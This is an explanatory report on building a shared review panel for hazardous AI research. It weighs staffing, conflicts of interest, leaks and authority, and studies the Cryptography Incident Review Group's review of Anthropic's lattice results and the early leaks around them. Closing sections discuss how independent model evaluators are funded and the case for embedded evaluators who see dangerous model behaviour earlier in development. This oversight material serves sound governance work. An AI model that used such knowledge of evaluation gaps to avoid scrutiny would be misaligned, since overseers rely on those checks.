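# Staffing, conflicts of interest and leaks in a shared review panel for hazardous AI research

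## What a shared hazard review panel does and why it is hard to build

A shared hazard review panel brings together members from several organizations to read AI research before publication and assess whether releasing it would be dangerous. The organization seeking review, called the submitting lab, sends the panel a manuscript, which can be a paper, a mathematical proof, code or a summary of unpublished work. A panel is advisory if the lab may ignore its verdict, and binding if it can penalize the lab for doing so. Some companies already review their own research in-house, but a shared panel adds judges who do not answer to the submitting lab. For example, a group of cryptographers read Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography before release and published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

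### What makes a manuscript hazardous

A manuscript is hazardous when publishing it would let somebody do serious harm that they could not otherwise do, or could not do so soon. Describing an attack that every criminal already knows therefore adds little danger, however severe the attack. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, pointed to the attention of malicious actors, the skills and resources they would need, and whether the return would justify their effort.

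Cyber security provided an example on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading AI companies, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A paper describing the methods could help attackers exploit the weaknesses before everyone had moved to newer systems. The companies told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and kept the methods to themselves.

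The standard case in biology is the 2011 dispute over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. The list of mutations helps people who watch for dangerous strains, but it would also help someone trying to build one. In AI training, a comparable paper might describe a cheap way to give a small model the hacking skill so far confined to a few expensive, closely guarded ones. The paper would contain no weapon, but anyone with modest hardware could follow it. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) notes that a sufficiently detailed paper could amount to releasing the model to a well-resourced reader, but that papers usually leave out too much for that.

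Withholding research also does harm. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that it can concentrate control of AI in a few rich groups, and that labs may cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Sceptics add that another group will probably find and publish the same thing. The weight these objections deserve depends on the field. Vendors can often patch a software flaw once they know of it, but nobody can immunise a population against a new virus in a week. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that the balance between attack and defence may not favour openness for biological risks. A sensible panel would still clear most of the research it reviews.

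### Peer review and model evaluation do other jobs

Peer reviewers judge whether a result is correct, new and significant, while hazard reviewers judge what people could do with it. Correctness can count against a paper in a hazard review, because a broken proof of an attack on encryption endangers hardly anyone. Hazard reviewers therefore have to check at least the dangerous part of the argument, and also know, for example, how quickly hospitals or banks can replace their software. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a coalition of companies and research groups, recommended a separate process for this reason. It also warned against judging a paper only by the risks its authors list, since authors would soon learn to list fewer.

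Conference ethics review comes closer, but many AI papers appear online without going through a conference. There was also little evidence on how well such review works when *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar et al., 2022) called for more research on its effects and more experiments with the process.

Model evaluators might measure how well a system finds software flaws. The developer can then add safeguards, restrict who uses the system or switch it off, but nobody can recall a published paper. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 at the latest, without government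 oversight. The body's tests would not catch a hazardous training method in a paper that comes with no model.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose five competing labs share a review panel. Together they submit 60 manuscripts a year, and three reviewers spend 12 hours each on every manuscript. That comes to 180 reviews and 2,160 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job. One of the five, Lab A, has written a paper on an AI system that finds and exploits flaws in the software that runs water plants.

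At intake, Lab A sends the paper over a secure channel, along with the date it hopes to publish. A small permanent staff logs the paper and records every authorized reader, meaning anyone permitted to see the manuscript or its summary, whether or not they review it. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, advised a comparable office to collect only the minimum information it needs to sort its reports, which is a good rule here too. At triage, the staff decide what kind of hazard the paper might pose and how urgent it is. Each of the 60 manuscripts gets three reviewers, so triage decides the order of review and the expertise each manuscript needs.

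The next step is to assign reviewers. Lab A's paper needs one reviewer who knows industrial control systems, one who knows AI agents, and ideally a third who has defended a utility. The staff check each candidate for a conflict of interest, which is a tie or stake that gives a reviewer a reason to consider anything besides the hazard. A candidate with a serious conflict steps aside from the case, which is called recusal.

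The reviewers then read the paper and try to work out what it would let an attacker do that was impossible before, how much skill that would take, and how long water companies would need to protect themselves. They may ask the authors questions. Twelve hours is enough to follow the argument closely but probably not to rebuild the system and test it.

They can reach four verdicts:

- **Publish.** The paper goes out as it stands.
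- **Redact.** Lab A reports the finding but leaves out the working attack. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) is a real case of this approach: the researchers told several Canadian government bodies about the threat and limited the details that would materially help an attacker.
- **Delay.** Lab A accepts an embargo, an agreement to keep the result confidential until a set date, while vendors write patches.
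- **Withhold.** The paper stays unpublished, though the people who must defend against the attack may still receive it.

Afterwards the panel has to decide what to keep. Deleting every copy means no one can steal the text from the panel, but reviewers then can't consult it if Lab A complains or someone uses the attack in the real world. One compromise is to keep the verdict, the reasons and a digital fingerprint that proves which version the reviewers read, and to destroy the text once the time for an appeal has passed.

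*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that appeals go to a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision. With committees of three, that means at least two new readers, so at least five people will have seen the paper. It also proposes that committee members sign a public log under their own names, which would make them accountable but would also let a thief identify whose laptops to target.

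### Four problems that pull against one another

A shared panel is hard to staff because few people can judge hazardous AI research, and most of them work for the authors' competitors. A reviewer employed by a rival has a conflict of interest, since they may gain from holding a paper back or from using what is in it. Every reader and every stored copy also makes a leak more likely. Finally, the panel lacks authority, because a firm can publish without asking it or ignore its answer.

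A panel could solve any one of these fairly easily if it let the others get worse. Adding reviewers, for example, catches more hazards but makes leaks more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a real hazard and each reading has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a leak, all independently. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent events happens is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of each. Three reviewers would then catch about 94% of hazards and six would catch more than 99%. But over the year's 60 manuscripts, going from three reviewers to six would raise the chance of at least one leak from about 16% to about 30%. The real tradeoff is probably worse, because reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the extra three would add less than the formula implies.

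Strict conflict-of-interest rules make the panel harder to staff. If the five labs submit equally, each submits 12 of the 60 manuscripts, and the other 48 come from its rivals. Barring all rivals from reviewing would leave the panel dependent on academics and other outsiders, and Partnership on AI observed that it is not uncommon for AI academics to hold a second post at a technology company.

If the panel's verdicts were binding, reviewers from one lab could delay a competitor's work, so conflicts of interest would matter more. An advisory panel avoids that, but it depends on the labs' willingness to submit work, and one bad leak could end it. O'Brien and colleagues found that fear of leaks was among the main reasons for AI companies not to report to government. The companies worried about losing intellectual property and trade secrets, and about their reputations.

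### What earlier AI proposals asked for

People in AI have been discussing these problems since 2019, when OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full model for fear of misuse. That March, OpenAI and Partnership on AI hosted a dinner at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and decided whether to publish invented breakthroughs, including a system for discovering software vulnerabilities. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley recounted in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the discussion leaned towards delay, since other labs might reach the same result within months or years. In a survey, 20 researchers were split between openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted groups, but they agreed that any restrictions should follow common standards. The dinner informed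 the 2021 white paper, which went no further than encouraging the field to explore an advisory body like the US government's biosecurity board.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, called for publication criteria and good channels for advice in a forum post, "Needed: AI infohazard policy" (dated September 21, 2020, in GreaterWrong's *Information hazards*). An infohazard is true information whose spread can cause harm. One commenter made the case for outside review by pointing out that if researchers consult senior colleagues, the least careful person no longer decides what gets out, but the least careful organization still does. Another thought it unwise to write rules without involving the wider AI field. Kosoy answered that the wider field was the very audience to keep such results from, which would rule out a panel of rivals. The AI company Conjecture later published an in-house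 policy that sorted information into secret, private and public, and thanked Kosoy for feedback. Conjecture says others praised the policy but none publicly committed to anything similar.

In 2022 Liang and colleagues, at Stanford, proposed a foundation models review board (foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models). The board would have judged outside researchers' requests for access to a company's models, so it was not a hazard panel, despite its name. Stanford's research center worked on other projects instead. Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* described a focus on benchmarking, and the center later ran an index of companies' transparency.

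The most developed scheme came from O'Brien and colleagues in 2024 and drew on interviews with 66 experts. They proposed a US government office that would receive reports of dangerous model capabilities and pass them to the agencies and companies able to respond. It would have handled 100 to 1,000 reports a year, most of which would have needed less close reading than a manuscript does. Mandatory reporting at the time rested on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

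| Proposal | Staffing | Conflicts | Leaks | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 dinner | Guests played the panel | Not tackled: the imaginary company judged its own work | Several guests doubted that big results would stay quiet | None |
| 2020 post and comments | A list of trusted people willing to advise in confidence | Barely touched | Tell few people, and avoid hinting that a secret exists | Voluntary; keeping to the policy earns trust |
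| 2022 Stanford board | At least three reviewers per request, from a board spanning academia, industry and civil society | The developer is one of the reviewers, but developers must not dominate the board | Openness by default, with exceptions | The developer decides, and the public can see when it departs from the advice |
| 2024 disclosure scheme | About 15 full-time staff and $8 million a year | Independent funding and staffing | Strict security and limited intake | A legal duty to report, but no veto over publication |

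None of the four worked out how to have one competitor's experts review another's secrets. Two proposals would change the problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes compulsory review, in which high-risk organizations submit results to verification authorities before publication. The law would then give reviewers their authority, but the staffing problem would remain. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discussed a plan under which the United States and China would let each other see all their AI research and could agree to ban parts of it. Rivals would then have few research secrets left to steal from one another, but many more people could leak something dangerous to everyone else.

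## A panel at work: the cryptographers' review of Anthropic's lattice results

In November 2026 a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had to handle a real manuscript, which none of those proposals had been tested on. An unreleased Claude model had found a new attack on the mathematics behind two encryption standards, and Anthropic let outside cryptographers read the results two weeks before it published them. The reviewers reached a clear and useful verdict, but word of the results got out early, and the rumours were far more alarming than the research.

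### What the cryptographers had to judge

Lattice cryptography protects secrets with problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM (for agreeing on secret keys) and ML-DSA (for digital signatures), use structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that makes them more efficient. Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. As the repeating blocks get larger, the algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had thought possible.

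An attack whose running time grows slowly can still take too many steps to be practical. When the number of blocks stays fixed, CIRG gives the running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the size of each block and the $O$ hides a constant. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old attack takes $2^n$ steps and a new one takes $n^{16\log_2 n}$, or $2^{16(\log_2 n)^2}$. For blocks of size 4,096, the new attack is much faster, taking $2^{2304}$ steps against $2^{4096}$. For blocks of size 256, it takes $2^{1024}$ steps and the old one only $2^{256}$. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix the size at 256 and get stronger by adding more blocks, which slows the new attack down further.

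CIRG concluded that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already impractical. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the two standards. The reviewers expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but left open whether the improvements would ever matter for real systems. They advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography (systems meant to resist quantum computers), to choose the highest security level they can support, and to make each scheme easy to replace.

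Part of the verdict relied on Anthropic's own account of what it had failed to find. The company said it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on structured or unstructured lattices. CIRG counted this, along with other results in the package, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are safe. But how much a failed search shows depends on how thorough it was, which an outsider can't easily check. CIRG asked AI labs to report in future what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they put into each.

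The reviewers also used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate its cost. This is a sensible way to judge a hazard, since an attacker would also try to improve the method. CIRG did not say which models it used. If they were a rival company's, unpublished material may have passed through that company's servers, and if they were Anthropic's, the reviewers were relying on the lab's own product to check its work. A panel should decide which models its reviewers may use before it receives its first manuscript.

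### From November 16 to November 30

The fullest account of the preparations is second-hand. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) is an AI-written summary of a report by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, on what Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation had said. By this account, Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, started an effort to coordinate AI labs, academics and NIST, the US standards agency. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then distributed a package of roughly 26 results.

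CIRG dates the handover to November 16 and says that "several of us" received the results, which suggests that some members did not. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to the US government the same day. The cryptographers had a lot to read in two weeks. The illustrative panel of five labs spends 36 reviewer-hours on each manuscript, so 26 separate manuscripts would take it 936 hours, more than two-fifths of its yearly total.

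Anthropic meant to publish on Wednesday, November 25, according to Drake. It moved the release to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and then to Monday, November 30. Meanwhile, its estimate of the number of operations the attack needs fell from about $2^{10,000}$ to about $2^{1000}$. CIRG's figure is higher than $2^{1000}$, and all of these figures are far more operations than anyone could carry out, but the drop shows how much the first estimate for a new attack can change.

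Secrecy began to break down on November 25, the original release date, when Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI labs were withholding one or more cryptographic bombshells. On Saturday the 28th the Guardian ran a headline about revelations that could cause "global chaos". By Sunday people on social media were discussing a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, an older form of encryption still common on the web. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a post warning that anyone would be able to pose as an authority that vouches for websites. Elon Musk answered a rumour about RSA with "I've heard this from a few people" and offered no evidence, according to *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret*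 (Novaknown, 2026).

That same Sunday, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, pointed his followers on X to CIRG's new website, which listed 21 cryptographers and a "forthcoming statement". Many readers took the formation of an emergency panel as a sign that something was seriously wrong. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Weis then wrote that CIRG was "not an Anthropic group" and that nobody should read his post as an announcement. Knodel (2026) noted in *How to Respond* the irony that a group formed to give measured guidance had fuelled the speculation. The existence of a panel that had already been reviewing manuscripts every month for a year would have revealed much less.

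Anthropic released four papers late on Monday, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Knodel pointed out that a machine-checked proof does not settle what a theorem means for security. CIRG's statement addressed this within hours by giving reporters an independent estimate of how much computation an attack would take. The Guardian still ran a headline that evening saying that Anthropic had cracked a form of data protection.

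### Who the reviewers were

CIRG names its 21 members, none of whom lists an affiliation with a frontier AI lab. Nineteen list a university or public research institute. The other two are Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research and Jonathan Rouach, who lists the company QEDIT and the standards effort ZKProof.org. Some of the academics also have business ties. Justin Thaler lists the venture capital firm a16z, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan lists Duality Technologies, an encryption company.

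So CIRG avoided the hardest staffing problem, which is having to ask Anthropic's direct competitors to judge its work. Universities have studied codebreaking openly for decades, and many of the best researchers stayed there, so CIRG could recruit from them. A panel on methods for training AI models would have far fewer outsiders to choose from.

The members serve in a personal capacity, so employers such as MIT and IBM do not have to answer for the verdict, but the reviewers still have the same salaries, shares and colleagues. Several also have a professional stake, because they specialize in lattice cryptography and a finding that structured lattices are weak would reflect on their field. These specialists were also the people best able to understand the attack. CIRG's site has no rules for handling either kind of conflict.

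The site also didn't explain how CIRG chooses cases or publishes its findings, and it claimed no formal authority, as Otto observed the day before the release. In practice, Anthropic decided which results to share and when to publish them. CIRG was an advisory panel, and its public statement doesn't record whether it recommended publication, suggested any cuts or asked for more time. In the statement, CIRG welcomes this kind of research "with responsible disclosure". Outsiders can't tell whether the review changed anything in the papers.

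### How word got out

Drake called the leaks inadvertent, according to Basis Desk. He thought the circle of outside reviewers was too large, and that they should have used an encrypted messaging app such as Signal instead of the workplace chat tool Slack. Only the people in a Signal conversation can read its messages, whereas the company that runs Slack, and sometimes a workspace's administrators, can also access messages sent there.

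The size of the circle is the more convincing explanation, since encryption does not stop a reader from talking. The circle also included Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency project Cardano, who had received a briefing on the results but is not among CIRG's 21 members. A panel gains little from vetting its reviewers carefully if the submitting lab briefs a second group on its own terms.

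Still, the reviewers were probably not the only source. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings. The labs were also keeping other cryptographic discoveries secret, and some of the rumours may have started with those. Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that he could not trace where the more frightening rumours had come from. Nobody outside knows how much of the weekend's alarm the review caused.

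The reviewers could not easily calm people down. Vaikuntanathan wrote on Sunday that some of the speculation was exaggerated and some "flat out wrong", but saying which parts were wrong would have hinted at which parts were right. *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, went further on Monday morning and said that the result did not involve RSA and should appear within 24 hours. This was reassuring, but it also narrowed down which systems the result could be about.

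Aaronson could not see why Anthropic didn't release the paper once the rumours started, since it posed no imminent threat. He seems right about this result, at least once the reviewers knew roughly how much computation the attack needed. Publishing without any independent estimate might have caused a different panic, because "AI breaks post-quantum encryption" would have been a defensible headline. A lab and a panel could agree at the outset that if a harmless result leaks, the lab will publish it early, and they could keep a short statement ready.

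### The title behind the hash

Before the release, Hoskinson posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, 64 in one common version. The same text always gives the same string, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to run the function backwards. Someone can therefore post the string first and reveal the text later, and anyone can confirm that they had the text when they posted the string.

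But anyone can also hash a guess and compare the two strings. Titles of mathematical papers follow conventions and reuse a small technical vocabulary, which limits the number of plausible titles. Michael DeBono guessed the correct one with help from two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable. Aaronson then published the title on his blog, several hours before Anthropic released the paper.

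If a title had ten billion plausible wordings, a computer that tested ten million a second against its fingerprint would get through them all in about 17 minutes. The usual remedy is to add a long string of random characters to the text before hashing it, and to keep that string private until the reveal. With 128 random bits added, each possible title has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ versions to test, which would take the same computer vastly longer than the age of the universe. Fingerprints of titles and one-word verdicts need this protection. Fingerprints of whole manuscripts are at less risk, because nobody can guess the exact text of a full paper.

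The title gave away quite a lot. It begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices" and then names the type of structured lattice affected. From this, Aaronson could tell readers which problems had been broken, that the attack needed a quantum computer and roughly how its running time grew. Fourteen minutes after the post went up, the first commenter was guessing at the technique. None of this mattered much, because nobody can run the attack. If the attack had been practical, a title like that would have shown a rival or a criminal that an answer existed and where to look for it.

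### Anthropic's shares and Bitcoin

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on November 30, a figure that Novaknown took from the financial site 24/7 Wall St. The papers came out only that evening, so their contents cannot explain the rise. Novaknown attributed it to the encryption rumours and a reported pre-announcement. Investors may have taken the rumours as a sign of how capable Anthropic's unreleased models were.

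But that same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to allow time to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) found no indication that the delay was connected with the rumoured breakthrough. Anthropic had also been on the stock market for less than a month. One day's price change isn't enough to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

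Bitcoin's sharpest fall came later and had a different trigger. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told government agencies to move to quantum-resistant encryption "immediately" and issued a joint statement with other agencies on recent advances. Bitcoin fell almost 14% the next day, to below $53,000, before recovering part of the loss, according to *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times. Analysts in that report also pointed to expected interest rate rises and an already weak appetite for risky investments. Bitcoin had lost almost a quarter of its value in November as investors withdrew money from Bitcoin funds, and it fell again, to $51,132, on December 4, according to *Bitcoin Falls on Mounting Encryption Security Concerns* (2026), a Dow Jones report on Morningstar.

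Nic Puckrin, an analyst quoted in the Dow Jones report, thought investors feared there were further breakthroughs that nobody had disclosed, since the published lattice papers did not directly threaten Bitcoin. If he was right, fear of secret findings moved the price more than the findings CIRG reviewed. There is no public evidence that any reviewer traded on what they had read. But for two weeks the authorized readers knew something about Anthropic's results that investors were guessing at, and a panel has to plan for that advantage.

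### The findings that went to the government instead

In their joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the undisclosed breakthroughs were real and that the government's announcement three days before had referred to the weaknesses they had found. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot fix them and the systems need replacing. The companies said that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

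They handled these results very differently. They kept their methods secret, restricted access to the findings and withheld the exact dates of discovery. They also tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop models from helping people develop new attacks. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, though they had earlier expected this to take several years. The statement mentions no outside reviewers.

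According to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA had asked both companies, before the rumours began, to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this when Faisal wrote. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. In their statement the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

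Keeping a practical attack within a small group is a reasonable way to protect people who have not yet replaced their systems, but it prevents anyone else from judging how serious the attack is. Two days before the companies' statement, Novaknown complained that the NSA's deadline rested on a secret, and that the finding carried weight precisely because nobody could check it. A few independent cryptographers could have read the methods and vouched publicly for the urgency without revealing them. But more people would then have known how to attack the internet's encryption, and the lattice review had just shown how hard it is to keep even a mild secret among many readers.

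CIRG's one public case was therefore easy in an important respect, because publishing was safe and everyone could check the panel's reasoning against the papers that evening. The case is good evidence that unpaid or lightly organized experts from outside the labs can assess a difficult result in two weeks.

 It says little about whether such a panel could persuade a lab to withhold something valuable, or keep quiet about an attack that worked.

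According to Basis Desk, Drake considered the review a net positive and said the organizers plan a second version of the group, ideally as an independent nonprofit. CIRG's site already invites people to offer help. A nonprofit could hire staff to keep a list of authorized readers and run a secure system for sharing drafts, which would address both of Drake's complaints. It would also need money, and the AI labs that want their results reviewed are among the most likely donors.

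## Finding people qualified to review

CIRG could recruit its cryptographers from universities, but a panel that reviews every kind of AI research would find much of the knowledge it needs inside a few competing companies.

### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer has to understand the method, predict how someone could misuse it, and judge how soon other people would discover it anyway. For Lab A's paper on water-plant software, a researcher who builds AI agents can tell whether the method works and whether an attacker could make it cheaper. An engineer at a water company knows which failures would endanger people and how long repairs take.

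People who understand misuse are spread across utilities, hospitals, security firms and public health agencies. Knowledge of the methods is much more concentrated, at least for research on training advanced models, because the experiments need computing power that few universities can afford and AI companies keep many of the results private. Outsiders can miss important evidence even when an assessment is published. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

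AI researchers have followed the computing power into industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Those figures predate ChatGPT, and jobs at the labs have probably become more attractive since. Gyges (2026) pointed out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands.

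Rivals are also best placed to say how soon others would find a result, because they may have found it already. Suppose a reviewer from Lab B knows that Lab B has already discovered Lab A's method. Telling the panel would weaken the case for withholding Lab A's paper but give away Lab B's secret. The panel's permanent staff could instead ask each lab in confidence and tell the reviewers only whether anyone else has the result.

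Older review boards deliberately mix different kinds of knowledge. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposed a committee for AI modelled mainly on biosafety committees. It also drew on the US boards that review research on human subjects, which need at least five members of varying backgrounds, including one with no tie to the institution. Jordan counted 11,913 of these boards in September 2019. Each can find most of its members locally, but a panel on advanced AI has to recruit from one small group of specialists.

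### How 200 candidates become ten

The illustrative panel needs 2,160 reviewer-hours a year. A volunteer who gave 60 hours could review five manuscripts, so the panel would need 36 volunteers. Suppose 200 people are qualified and 140 of them work at the five labs. Half of the other 60 have financial ties to a lab, and a third of the rest are available:

$$(200-140)\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3}=10$$

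The panel would find it harder to cover every field than to find enough reviewing time. Ten volunteers would supply 600 hours, enough for 50 of the year's 180 reviews. Two full-time employees could easily supply the remaining hours, but they could not cover cryptography, virology, industrial control systems and the training of large models. Even the ten volunteers, spread evenly over five fields, would provide only two specialists in each, and every manuscript needs three reviewers.

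These figures are invented, but they help compare remedies. If higher pay doubled the share of people available, the panel would have 20 reviewers instead of ten. It would also have 20 if it accepted outsiders with financial ties. Doing both would give it 40, who could supply 2,400 hours. Admitting the labs' own researchers would help more. If a third of the 140 were available, about 47 would join. For any given submission, about 37 of them would work for a rival of the submitting lab. All 37 would have a conflict of interest, and recusing them would mean losing them as reviewers for that submission.

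### Six places to look

| Source | Expertise | Independence | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current lab staff | Best on new training methods | Weakest, since they work for a rival | Low if their employers donate the time | Fast, if employers release them |
| Former lab staff | Strong at first, then dated | Depends on shares, friendships and plans to return | Moderate to high | Fast |
| Academics | Strong in cryptography and biology, patchier on large-scale training | Often good, but many consult for companies | Low | Slow in term time |
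| Outside evaluators | Strong on testing models, narrower elsewhere | Disputed | High, because they compete with labs for staff | Fast if under contract |
| Government institutes | Strong on security, and may hold secret intelligence | Free of commercial rivalry, but governments have their own interests | Taxpayers bear it | Varies with clearances and procedure |
| Permanent panel staff | Good at first, but needs upkeep | Best, if no single lab controls their pay | High | Fastest |

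Reviewers from an intelligence agency can have a conflict of interest, because the agency may want to keep an attack secret so that it can use it, while the panel is trying to get the weakness repaired. Government agencies that defend networks are a better fit, though a lab may worry about who they will share its manuscript with.

Permanent staff are expensive, but large AI companies can afford them. The budget that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for their disclosure office comes to about $530,000 a year per employee. At that rate, six permanent reviewers would cost $3.2 million a year, or $640,000 for each of the five labs. Reading all 60 manuscripts would take only about a fifth of their time. They could spend much of the rest on their own research, since reviewers who only read other people's work gradually lose touch with the field.

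Recruiting qualified reviewers would be difficult. METR's founder explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore has to compete with the labs for people who might otherwise work there, and its *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs.

### How outside evaluators are paid

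Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are obvious candidates because they already employ people who can judge advanced AI and handle confidential material. They mainly test models and safety practices, but many of the skills involved also apply to reviewing manuscripts. The dispute over recruiting them is mostly about money.

METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its earlier rule, according to elizabethbarnes, let individual lab employees donate as long as they supplied less than half of its funding. METR still accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models.

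Transluce, another nonprofit, does accept gifts from lab employees. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The gifts came without restrictions, and Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control. But the donors' wealth depends partly on how their employers fare, so a report that damages a lab could shrink its employees' next gifts.

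Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates, and argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger, established industries. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. These rules stop a lab from paying for a particular verdict, though the lab can still decline to hire Apollo again.

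The consulting firm Accenture, which will evaluate Anthropic's models, has extensive commercial ties to Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the partnership that covers the evaluations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither yet existed.

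Critics doubt that even the nonprofits are independent. Gyges argued that free tokens are worth cash and that METR's staff have friends at the labs, which METR had disclosed. He also traced $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspected that Coefficient Giving had always meant the money for METR, but conceded that he could not prove it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that others have attacked evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

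*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) described a revolving door between AI companies, their wealthy backers and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its employment question covers only current work for the company or a direct competitor, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there at the time. METR disclosed the talks, but could still truthfully answer "No" to the employment question.

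Bak-Coleman also found that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. In 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a hazard panel would have to ask about such investments before sending Goodfire an OpenAI manuscript.

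The evaluators accept part of this criticism. METR's founder wrote that the organization was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a published report, but it helps less with a hazard verdict because outsiders often can't read the manuscript to check whether the reviewer was fair.

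If the five labs paid equal fees into a common fund for the panel several years in advance, no single lab could punish a harsh verdict by cutting off funds. The labs would still have a common interest in lenient reviewers, so a foundation or government should pay part of the cost.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators working inside the company access similar to its employees', and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. The argument for such access is that evaluators without it see too little of a model's development and see it too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some dangerous behaviour appears much earlier in development.

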